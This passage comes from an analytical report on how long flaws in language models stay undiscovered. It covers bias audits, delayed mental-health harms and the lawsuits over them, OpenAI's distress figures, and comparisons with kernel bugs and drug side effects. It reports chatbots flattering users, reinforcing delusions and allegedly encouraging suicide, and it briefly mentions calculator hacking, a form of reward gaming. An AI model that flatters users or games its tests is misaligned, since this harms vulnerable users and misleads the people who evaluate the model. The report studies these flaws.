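But a pattern that fails the test may still be real. With so few questions, JANUS would usually miss a real difference of 15 points, and a difference had to be about 36 to 47 points for JANUS to have an 80% chance of detecting it. It could not have found the two-point gap in GPT-3.5-turbo's hiring decisions. The decoys also added little. A standard statistical correction for many comparisons, followed by the same second test, confirmed the same six patterns and produced fewer false alarms in simulations. An auditor can get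 most of the benefit by using that correction and checking the results on new data.

Young and Matthews applied such a correction when they audited 17 models for bias in pain treatment. They varied the patient's race and sex, either stating them or implying them with a name. In the larger of their two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after the correction. The models' pain ratings were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than one point out of ten. Estimates for opioid decisions were much less certain, and the smaller study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. Across models and settings, the share of answers that gave the same White male patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%.

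With a larger sample, an audit can find smaller flaws without raising more false alarms. Gao and colleagues used 24,024 pairs per model, enough to confirm racial gaps of well under one point even after correcting for testing 14 models. The gaps of about 0.4 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast were not statistically significant after the correction, so they could be real biases or chance.

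## Harms that appear long after the conversation

Audits are better at finding flaws that show in the answers themselves than flaws where each answer looks harmless on its own and the damage builds up in the user over weeks or months, as with emotional dependence on a chatbot or delusions that a chatbot reinforces. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis, rarely with a single tipping point. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review that relies heavily on media reports, finds a common path in which users move from practical questions to personal ones and the chatbot's agreement then strengthens a false belief.

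### How delay hides the cause

The people affected may never connect the harm with the model. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a London emergency department with delusions and hallucinations. They found thousands of chatbot messages only after taking away her phone. The messages had begun three months earlier and included replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She believed these replies, so she had no reason to report them as errors. Doctors may also miss the link. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, reports that some patients don't tell their doctor what they told the chatbot, even when the doctor knows they use one.

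A longer delay between a conversation and a crisis also leaves more time for other possible causes to arise, such as a divorce, a lost job or a new medicine. The girl had a cold and a slight fever, so her doctors sensibly carried out extensive physical tests. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man whose manic episode they attribute to drugs, although a chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice.

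Finally, the developer may have replaced the model by the time the harm appears. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and gave ChatGPT a new default model in August 2025, about 15 months later. If a flaw in GPT-4o took two years to cause visible damage, most people would have moved to another model before anyone noticed. Investigators would struggle to reproduce the flaw, and the developer could truthfully say that its current model behaves better.

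### From a warning to the courts

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a professor at Aarhus University in Denmark, warned in August 2023 that chatbots might trigger or sustain delusions in people prone to psychosis. *Chatbots and delusions* acknowledges that the warning was speculative at the time. No cases had been verified, according to PsyPost, and Østergaard illustrated the risk with imagined ones, such as a user who thinks a foreign intelligence agency is spying on him through the chatbot. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* reports that over the next two years he heard from many users and, more often, their relatives.

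By the summer of 2025, several international news outlets were reporting on people who had apparently developed severe delusions after long and intensive chatbot use. On 15 August, Psychiatric Times (2025) wrote that OpenAI had "belatedly admitted" in July that ChatGPT had caused mental health problems.

Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and that the company failed to warn them of known dangers. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports that he had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. The company said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11, that people he trusted had ignored his requests for help, and that a higher dose of medication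 had worsened his depression. It also accused him of breaking its terms of use. The chat logs are sealed, so outsiders can't judge how fairly either side describes them.

Seven more suits followed in California that month. Orlins writes in *Objection*, a newsletter that supports the families, that four concern suicides and three allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions that led to psychiatric hospital care. In another case, relatives of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025, allege that ChatGPT fed his belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the complaint also mentions his 2018 divorce and his struggles with alcohol. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed the suit to proceed alongside a related one in a state court but did not decide whether ChatGPT was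 to blame.

Florida then sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general did so on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The eight suits mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, and cite the models' flattery as a way of making users dependent. Private plaintiffs filed more suits the same week, including two alleging that psychosis developed over several months of using ChatGPT, according to *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (IT-Online, 2026).

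By 1 December 2026, one San Francisco judge was overseeing 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question, still open, was whether ChatGPT is a product, which would make OpenAI subject to strict product liability, or a service, as the company argues.

### What OpenAI counted

On 27 October 2025, more than two years after Østergaard's warning, OpenAI first published figures on how many of its users were in distress. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show certain signs in a given week. The table's third column applies those shares to the 800 million weekly users that Altman had claimed earlier that month, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. The last two columns give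 the share of acceptable replies on OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests.

| Signs in a given week | Share of users | Number of users | GPT-5, August version | GPT-5, October version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

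The first two rows count people who showed signs of distress, whatever the cause. Many would have been ill without ChatGPT, and some may have found it helpful. The estimates are also sensitive to small errors, because OpenAI tolerates some false alarms to catch more real cases. If its system caught every real case of psychosis or mania but wrongly flagged one in 2,000 other users, a true share of 0.02% would appear as 0.07%, and about five in seven flagged users would be false alarms.

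OpenAI had long tested its models' replies about suicide and self-harm, but it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to its standard tests only that October. The August version scored worst in these two new areas, which again suggests that developers mostly fix what they measure. However, OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which partly explains the low initial scores.

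### How many extra cases would stand out

Suppose a million people use a chatbot for a year, and 5% of them, an expected 50,000, would develop depression that year anyway. By the standard used earlier for background complaints, an excess is distinguishable from chance once it reaches about 670 cases, which is three times the square root of 50,000.

That assumes we know the ordinary rate exactly, but chatbot users may differ from other people, for example by being lonelier to begin with. If such differences could make their ordinary rate 10% higher, an excess must also be larger than that 10%. All the inputs in this table are illustrative.

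| Condition | Users | Ordinary cases in a year | Extra cases needed, ordinary rate known | Extra cases needed, rate could be 10% higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common (5% a year) | 1 million | 50,000 | 670 | 5,700 |
| Common (5% a year) | 100 million | 5 million | 6,700 | 507,000 |
| Rare (0.03% a year) | 1 million | 300 | 52 | 85 |
| Rare (0.03% a year) | 100 million | 30,000 | 520 | 3,500 |

A larger user base reduces the effect of chance, but not the uncertainty about the ordinary rate. With 100 million users, a chatbot could cause half a million cases of depression a year without the total looking clearly abnormal. For the rare condition, far fewer extra cases would make the total look abnormal, but they would still be hard to see locally. A clinic that normally treats 50 new patients a year would gain about nine from the 17% increase in the third row, and its numbers already vary by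 about seven from year to year.

Delay makes the comparison even harder because researchers need to know who was using the faulty version months or years earlier. If only a third of the people they count as users had used it, the proportional excess of harm among that third would have to be three times as large to produce the same excess in the whole group.

A patient's chatbot use is, by itself, weak evidence that the chatbot caused their illness. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports that surveys suggest roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health, though some of these surveys covered only people who already used chatbots. If people who develop psychosis use chatbots at those rates, 250 to 500 of every 1,000 such patients would have used one for their mental health even if chatbots were harmless.

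A transcript in which a model tells a user that he has uncovered a conspiracy can link his delusion to the model, which a count of cases or the mere fact that he used a chatbot cannot do. The transcript still doesn't show that he would have stayed well without the model. Depression that follows a year of slightly worse friendships leaves no such transcript, which may be why delusions attracted attention first.

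### What doctors wrote down

Two studies searched medical records for links between chatbot use and harm that doctors had already noticed. In one, Østergaard and colleagues screened the records of nearly 54,000 Danish patients with mental illness (Fortune, 2026). They searched for terms that included misspellings such as "ChatGBT" and found 181 notes about 126 patients. They found potentially harmful consequences of chatbot use in 38 patients, most often worse delusions, which affected 11 (PsyPost).

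Such notes became more common over time, though that could be because more people were using chatbots and more doctors were asking about them. Aarhus University's *New research* says the recorded cases are only a small part of the total. That is probably right, because a case could be found only if a doctor had heard about the chatbot and written it down.

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients at an American medical centre from December 2022 to April 2026. The researchers found 28 patients with psychosis whose chatbot use had apparently made it worse. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 patients with psychosis who had used AI in neutral ways, such as looking up recipes. The researchers suggest that people are especially vulnerable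 early in the illness. Doctors may also ask more questions about possible causes when a patient is new.

Few of these patients had been well beforehand, and 25 had previously taken psychiatric medication. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and set off new symptoms in a healthy person in only three.

Doctors recorded 24 of the 28 interactions after the release of GPT-4o, a model known for flattery. Some of this imbalance would be expected anyway, because more than half of the study period fell after the release and ChatGPT's traffic was growing rapidly. Bergson and colleagues say their design can't establish causation. They also see their rate of 0.013% as consistent with OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This agreement means little, because their figure is a share of patients over more than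 three years and OpenAI's is a share of messages.

Nobody routinely tracked such cases when they first began to accumulate. According to a Psychiatric Times article of 7 October 2025, there was no known systematic monitoring of chatbot harms.

### Following users over time

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing users in advance and measuring them repeatedly. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of communication mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or free choice). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use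 that harms a person's life.

| Comparison | Random assignment? | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either voice, compared with text | Yes | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Personal topics, compared with free choice | Yes | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| More time per day, compared with less | No | Higher | Higher | Higher |

The most widely applicable finding is that people who spent longer with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent, and saw less of other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. It is also the least certain finding, because participants chose how long to talk. Time with the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have talked to it more.

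Even the first two comparisons are not purely experimental, because the researchers adjusted for daily use, which the conditions affected. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text and 6.16 with the engaging voice. The differences were also small, and the advantages of voice faded among heavier users.

Participants in the study as a whole became slightly less lonely and also socialised less, but the season could explain both changes because no group went without a chatbot. The study also provided little evidence about delusions. If OpenAI's weekly estimate applied to this group, fewer than one of the 981 participants would be expected to show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Participants used the chatbot for about five minutes a day on average, far less than the prolonged use described in the press.

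In a longer study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, which offers chatbots with fictional personalities, and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who were heavily engaged at the start tended to stay that way. Those who were still heavily engaged a year later reported lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. Early engagement did not predict lower well-being a year later once the researchers accounted for later engagement and initial well-being.

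If this pattern is causal, a survey in the first month would miss most of the harm, because the harm depends on continued engagement. But the associations were small. The researchers also measured later engagement, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so unhappiness may have come first. About 63% of the original participants did not complete the second survey, and the people who suffered most may have been among them.

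There is also evidence that such use is not inherently addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with an AI companion or playing word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. However, we may learn little from a trial of ordinary volunteers about the small minority who become dependent.

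### Whether the flaw was visible all along

Alternatively, people may have seen the behaviour early, and only its consequences came late. If so, most of the delay was in taking the behaviour seriously.

Researchers knew that language models flattered users well before the April 2025 update, and Østergaard had described the danger in 2023. The 28-day study appeared in March 2025, and four of its 11 authors worked at OpenAI. The company therefore had its own evidence about emotional dependence seven months before it made emotional reliance a standard test.

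According to Orlins's summary of the complaint in the Raine case, OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam Raine's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. The two sides disagree about what caused his death, but both accounts imply that software detected signs of danger while the conversations were still going on.

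Those flags applied to his messages, though, and a system that detects a user's distress doesn't necessarily detect that the model's replies are making it worse. The earlier warnings were also less conclusive than they look in hindsight. In 2023 nobody knew whether chatbots would cause delusions in many people or almost none, and a company that acted on every plausible warning would have had many to address. Mild agreement is pleasant in a short conversation and may become dangerous only after thousands of messages with a vulnerable person, and few tests covered conversations like that.

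The competing explanation therefore fits the behaviour better than it fits the harm. If we count flattery as a flaw whether or not it has hurt anyone, people discovered it early. Evidence of how badly it could hurt some users came late, and there is still no reliable figure for how many. OpenAI could have looked for that evidence sooner, without waiting for a lawsuit, because its weekly estimates came from conversations it already held.

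A flaw can also persist after it is recognized early. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, had used ChatGPT for nearly three years for things like homework and hiking routes. His parents allege that from January 2026 it drew him into dark philosophical discussions, and that it failed to alert anyone after he asked on 30 March about ending his life, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). He died on 22 April. His father told Focal News that the family had never worried about the technology, and that they had no information for three months while the police investigated his son's devices. These conversations began more than two months after OpenAI announced its improved replies. If the allegations are correct, the company already knew about this kind of failure, but his family could not see it until after his death.

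## How long defects stay hidden in software and medicines

Nobody has compiled a list of thousands of language model flaws with the dates each one appeared and was recognised. Software developers and drug regulators have kept dated records of defects for decades, so those records give a better idea of which kinds of defect stay hidden longest.

Comparing language models with software and medicines has limits. A software bug is usually a few wrong lines that a programmer can read and correct, but a model's tendency to flatter people can't be traced to a line of code. A medicine may stay chemically identical for decades, whereas a company may replace a model within months. Software records also tend to show when a bug was fixed rather than when someone first noticed it. These records are therefore more useful for comparing kinds of defect than for predicting how long a model's flaw will last.

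### 125,000 bugs in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on Android phones, servers and many other devices. When its developers fix a bug, they often add a "Fixes:" line identifying the change that introduced it. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, collected these lines from the kernel's history since April 2005 and counted the days between each faulty change and its fix. This produced 125,183 pairs of faulty changes and fixes, nearly all of them usable.

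The median bug lifetime was 0.7 years, or about eight months, but a minority of bugs lasted so long that the mean was 2.1 years.

If every bug had the same chance of discovery each day, a median of 0.7 years would give a mean of about one year. The data fit much better if some bugs are far easier to find than others, as in the earlier probability model. Both predictions in this table use a median of 0.7 years.

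| Time since the bug appeared | Unfixed in Qu's data | Predicted if all bugs have the same rate | Predicted if rates follow an exponential distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 43% | 37% | 41% |
| 5 years | 13.5% | 0.7% | 12% |
| 10 years | 4.2% | 0.005% | 6.5% |

Other mixtures of rates might fit equally well, and discovery rates may have changed as testing improved. But about one in seven bugs remained after five years, whereas a single rate shared by all bugs would have left almost none.

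Lifetimes also differed by type of bug:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bugs | Mean, years | Median, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race condition | The result depends on which of two overlapping operations finishes first | 1,188 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Integer overflow | A number becomes too large for the space reserved for it | 298 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Memory leak | The program doesn't release memory it has finished using | 2,846 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
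| Deadlock | Operations wait for each other forever | 1,683 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Null-pointer fault | The program tries to use an address that points to nothing | 4,931 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

A race condition may need timing that occurs once in a million runs, so a developer who repeats the same steps will probably see nothing wrong. Null-pointer faults typically crash the program as soon as they occur. *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001) shows how the resulting error report can lead straight to the faulty line. The two types therefore differ in how easily people notice and trace them as well as in how often they trigger, and the lifetimes don't show how much each difference contributes. Some null-pointer faults also stay hidden for a long time, probably because they occur only in situations that rarely arise in ordinary use.

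Qu assigned bug types by searching for keywords in developers' messages, which left about 68,000 bugs unclassified. Some of the "race conditions" may never have caused a failure, because developers also fix races they only suspect. The averages in Qu's follow-up, *Who Writes the Bugs?* (2026), differ slightly, but race conditions still have the longest, at 5.0 years.

One memory fault in an operating system kernel lasted from August 2006 to August 2025. A developer fixing a deadlock accidentally made the kernel count some network records twice, so it never released them. The damage built up slowly until part of the system could no longer shut down. The developer who fixed the fault could reproduce it in about 20 minutes by running a particular stress test in a loop. The fault lasted 19 years because hardly anyone created those conditions and because the visible failure came long after the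 error.

### Bugs that nobody has found

Qu's data include only fixed bugs, so they exclude every bug that is still hidden. This makes recent code look better than it is. Bugs introduced in 2022 had a mean lifetime of 0.8 years, but Qu collected the data in January 2026, so none of them could have lasted much more than four years.

To avoid this problem, Qu compared the share of bugs that developers fixed within a year, which rose from 0% for bugs introduced in 2010 to 69% for those introduced in 2022. Qu calls this real progress, but it is implausible that developers fixed none of the 2010 bugs within a year. They probably rarely wrote "Fixes:" lines at the time, so a bug from 2010 usually appears in the data only if it survived until the practice became common. The rise from 54% for 2018 to 69% for 2022 is more believable, though changes in record-keeping could explain part of that too.

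Recorded lifetimes can also be too short for older bugs, because the record starts around 2005. A bug fixed in 2010 can't have a recorded lifetime of more than about five years, even if it dates from the 1990s. Bugs fixed in 2025 had a mean lifetime of 2.8 years, compared with 2.1 years for the whole history. Qu considers the 2.8-year figure biased by a backlog of old bugs, but the 2.1-year figure leaves out part of many old bugs' lifetimes. The longest lifetime in the data, 20.7 years, is about the longest the method could have produced.

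Even the date of discovery can be ambiguous. In January 2020 a developer added a networking feature that lacked a safety check. Another developer noticed this in January 2024 and added one, although he had not managed to crash the kernel. A year later, a security researcher found a way around the new check. The fault took four years to discover if discovery means noticing it, or five if it means showing that it was dangerous.

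In *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (2001), Chou, Yang and colleagues wrote programs that searched kernel code for violations of particular rules, and ran them on 21 versions released over seven years. The searches showed when each bug appeared and when, if ever, it disappeared, so the study could include bugs that nobody had reported or repaired. Of the 786 bugs used to estimate lifetimes, 363 were still in the latest version. The researchers counted a bug that was still present after three years as having lasted at least three years, a standard method in medical studies where some patients are still alive when the study ends.

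Chou and colleagues found a mean bug lifetime of about 1.8 years and a median of 1.25. They studied only a few kinds of fairly simple error, so the similarity to Qu's 2.1 years doesn't show that discovery has stayed equally slow. The lifetimes of their bugs also had a shorter tail, as we would expect from a narrower group.

The researchers' own search, which used a new tool, shortened some of these lifetimes. They had reported several hundred errors to the kernel's developers, and 95 bugs disappeared in the next version, compared with four in the version after that. When the researchers treated the eventual lifetimes of those 95 bugs as unknown, the mean rose to 2.5 years and the median to 1.7.

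### What automated testing may have changed

Qu found that bugs in graphics code lasted 1.4 years on average, compared with 4.2 years for bugs in code that handles CAN, a communication system used in cars and factories. Qu attributes much of the difference to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software huge numbers of unusual inputs and checks for failures. Graphics code has its own fuzzing systems, while the CAN code probably gets less testing.

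Graphics code has other advantages, however. Its faults can appear on screen, where users notice them, and it has unusually active developers. One of them, Chris Wilson, fixed 1,242 bugs that had lasted half a year on average. Comparing the same code before and after fuzzing began would give better evidence of fuzzing's effect.

The ages of the bugs that developers fixed in 2025 give some further support to Qu's explanation. In networking code, their mean age was 5.2 years, compared with 2.9 years in the full history, so developers were still finding many old bugs. In graphics code, the bugs fixed in 2025 were no older on average than those in the full history. Graphics code may have had few old bugs left, although it could also contain bugs that its tests can't reach.

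Testing a program by running it finds a bug only if the test triggers it. Reading the code can find bugs without triggering them, and Hatton points out that inspections find many faults that would never cause a failure in practice. VulnBERT, a program Qu trained, also checks code without running it, by estimating whether a change is likely to introduce a bug. It gave the 2006 change that caused the 19-year fault a 72% risk. On changes from 2024, it caught 92% of those that introduced known bugs and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the safe ones. But Qu trained it on bugs that people had already found, so it may miss kinds that nobody has recognised.

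Some mistakes are hard to notice because they are omissions. Glass (1981) found in *Persistent Software Errors* that most errors that remained once large programs were in use occurred because the code lacked a step the problem required. The omission may have no effect until a user encounters the situation the missing step was meant to handle.

### IBM faults that almost never caused a failure

The kernel data don't include how many machines ran each faulty piece of code, so a bug may have lasted ten years because it was hard to trigger or because few people used the affected feature. Shape of Code's *Call graph neighbourhood and fault prediction* (2026) argues that reliable fault prediction is almost impossible without such usage data.

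IBM knew how much customers used its machines because it charged them by usage. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, names Edward Adams's 1984 study of IBM software as one of the few that include usage data. Adams analysed design errors that customers had reported between 1975 and 1980 and estimated how often each would cause a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) report in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running time. Ladkin (2005) gives the same figure as 60,000 months in *Taking Software Seriously*, but describes the third as a share of customers' reports rather than of the faults. The two descriptions agree if each report concerned a different fault. Hatton says that only around 2% of the faults caused most of the failures that customers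 observed.

If a program had 1,000 faults in these proportions, 20 would cause most of the failures and more than 300 would almost never cause any. A customer with one machine would be very unlikely to meet any particular one of those 300. But a fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years on one machine causes about one a year across 5,000 machines, which is how customers could report such rare faults. Adams's sample excludes faults that no customer had met, so the true share of extremely rare faults was probably higher than a third.

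Finding more of these faults makes a program only slightly more reliable. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a military-style command and control system in which engineers tried to fix each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. Repairs can also do damage, and Hatton cites a finding that one correction in seven was itself faulty. Adams concluded that once a program had been in use for a long time, a typical customer was usually better off installing fixes only for problems they had encountered.

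However, usage data don't make a failure easier to trace. Hatton uses "diagnostic distance" for the number of changes inside a program between an error and its visible result. He and a colleague once spent three months, on and off, tracing a small difference between two computers' results to a single line in a package of more than 70,000 lines. In medicine, years may pass between a patient taking a drug and the harm becoming visible.

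### How doctors report suspected side effects

Before a medicine goes on sale, a few thousand people may take it in trials. This is enough to find common side effects but not rare ones. If none of the 3,000 people in a trial has a particular harm, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, by the rule of three. Once the medicine is on sale, regulators depend partly on spontaneous reporting, in which doctors, pharmacists and patients report harm they suspect a medicine caused, without having to prove it. Britain began its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, in response to thalidomide, and the World Health Organization started an international programme in 1968.

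*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review of 37 studies, found that typically about 94% of suspected reactions were never reported to a regulator. The 6% reporting rate is still several times the 1% assumed in the probability model for people who notice a flaw in a chatbot, and many of the people who report drug reactions are trained to recognise illness.

Regulators rarely know exactly how many people took a medicine, so they often compare reports about that medicine with reports about others. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 reports about a new painkiller mention liver failure, compared with 5 of every 1,000 reports about all other medicines. The ratio is four, which gives investigators a reason to look more closely. The ratio can't show that the painkiller caused the liver failure, because doctors may have prescribed it to sicker people or reported more cases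 after reading about the problem in the news. The comparison also works only if someone suspects the medicine.

### Thalidomide, rofecoxib and diethylstilbestrol

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957, and doctors later prescribed it for morning sickness too. It caused severe birth defects, most famously missing or shortened arms and legs, in around 10,000 children worldwide. In November 1961 a Hamburg paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, warned the company about the link, and it withdrew the drug in West Germany later that month. An Australian obstetrician, William McBride, independently suspected the same link. In a letter to *The Lancet* that December, he wrote that almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide in pregnancy had multiple severe abnormalities, compared with a usual rate of about 1.5% for abnormalities of any kind. He asked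 whether other doctors had seen the same.

Limb defects of this kind had been so rare that many doctors had never seen one, so a few cases in one hospital were enough to cause alarm. It still took four years to recognize thalidomide as the cause. The drug did its damage mainly during a few weeks of early pregnancy, and the defects appeared months later. A doctor who saw one affected baby might blame heredity, and no central office collected such cases. The first known victim, a Grünenthal employee's daughter, was born in December 1956, before the drug was on sale. Thalidomide is the best example of a salient defect, but it also shows that a shocking defect can take years to explain when the cause is hard to see.

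American regulators approved the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. It increased the risk of heart attacks, which were already common among the older people who took it for arthritis. In the trial that led Merck to withdraw it, heart attacks, strokes and related events occurred at a rate of 1.50 per 100 patients a year on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo. A doctor with 50 patients on the drug would therefore see about one extra case every three years, and could not tell which case the drug had caused. By the earlier formula for comparing two rates, researchers would need to follow about 3,400 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

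Merck withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004, more than five years after its approval. In a large trial published in November 2000, 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart, which the trial could not rule out because it had no placebo group. Jüni and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* in 2004 that the combined results of several trials had made the danger clear by the end of 2000. Recognition took 18 months if dated to the trial's publication, or five years if dated to the withdrawal. Rofecoxib is the closest medical counterpart to a statistical flaw. Researchers found its danger by comparing groups of patients, and without those trials, doctors might have taken much longer to notice it.

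Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen. American regulators approved its use in pregnancy in 1947, and doctors kept prescribing it to prevent miscarriage after a 1953 trial found that it didn't work. In April 1971, Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer reported on eight young women with a vaginal cancer that was extremely rare at their age. Seven of their mothers had taken DES during pregnancy, compared with none of the mothers of 32 similar women without the cancer. With four comparison women for each patient, the chance of all seven exposures falling among the patients by coincidence was about 1 in 78,000.

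DES is the clearest case of harm delay, because the damage appeared in the next generation. Once the daughters reached their teens and twenties, doctors needed only a handful of cases to discover the link, because the cancer was so rare. In 1984, Greenberg and colleagues reported that women who had taken DES in pregnancy also had about 40% more breast cancer than other women. That was 13 years after doctors linked DES to the daughters' cancer, even though people already knew by then that DES could cause cancer. Breast cancer is common, so the extra cases were harder to notice. It can also take decades to develop, which explains part of the delay.

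| Medicine | On sale for this use | Recognition | Delay | Main property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | October 1957 | November 1961 | 4 years | High salience, which helped discovery |
| Rofecoxib | May 1999 | November 2000 (strong warning) or September 2004 (withdrawal) | 1.5 or 5 years | Harm visible only in comparisons |
| DES, cancer in daughters | 1947 | April 1971 | 24 years | Harm delay |

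Three famous cases aren't enough to estimate an average delay for medicines. They also come from different periods. Thalidomide went on sale before most countries had schemes for reporting side effects, while rofecoxib went through large modern trials. If both drugs had appeared in 1957, doctors would probably have recognised thalidomide's limb defects long before rofecoxib's heart attacks.

### What carries over to language models

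Race conditions are the best software comparison for a flaw that appears on some attempts and not on others. Their median lifetime was nearly four times that of null-pointer faults, which supports the idea that faults take longer to discover when people can't reproduce them. Kernel developers can read the code around a suspected race and work out what would happen if the timing changed. A language model has no equivalent code to inspect, so its developers have to rely more on repeated trials. They can run these easily, whereas a doctor can't repeat a patient's pregnancy under the same conditions.

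Frequent new versions make model flaws harder to compare with bug lifetimes. A kernel bug normally stays until somebody changes the code, but retraining a model may remove a flaw that nobody knew about. If a model's flaws had the same spread of discovery rates as the kernel's bugs, about 58% would still be hidden when the company replaced the model after six months. Some of these would disappear with the old model, and others would pass to its successor, as flattery and calculator hacking did. A list of discovered flaws would leave out the ones that disappeared and might give the inherited ones too late a starting date.

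Inherited flaws are also hard to date because a developer may have no record of which change introduced them. The kernel's "Fixes:" lines record this for software, though only about 28% of the kernel changes that mention a fix contain a proper "Fixes:" line. A company could keep a similar list by testing whatever older versions of its model it still has each time it confirms a flaw. For medicines, prescription records can show who took a drug years earlier. For chatbots, the developer holds most of the equivalent information.

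As in the probability model, having many users mainly speeds up the discovery of rare but obvious faults. An IBM software fault that caused one failure in 5,000 years of running time would cause more than five a day if the software ran constantly on ten million machines. By contrast, prescribing rofecoxib to more people didn't give each doctor more patients to compare.

Giving DES to more patients would not have revealed its harm much sooner. If ten times as many women had taken it in 1947, a few unusually early cancers in their daughters might have given some warning, but most of the cancers would still not have appeared until the daughters had grown up.
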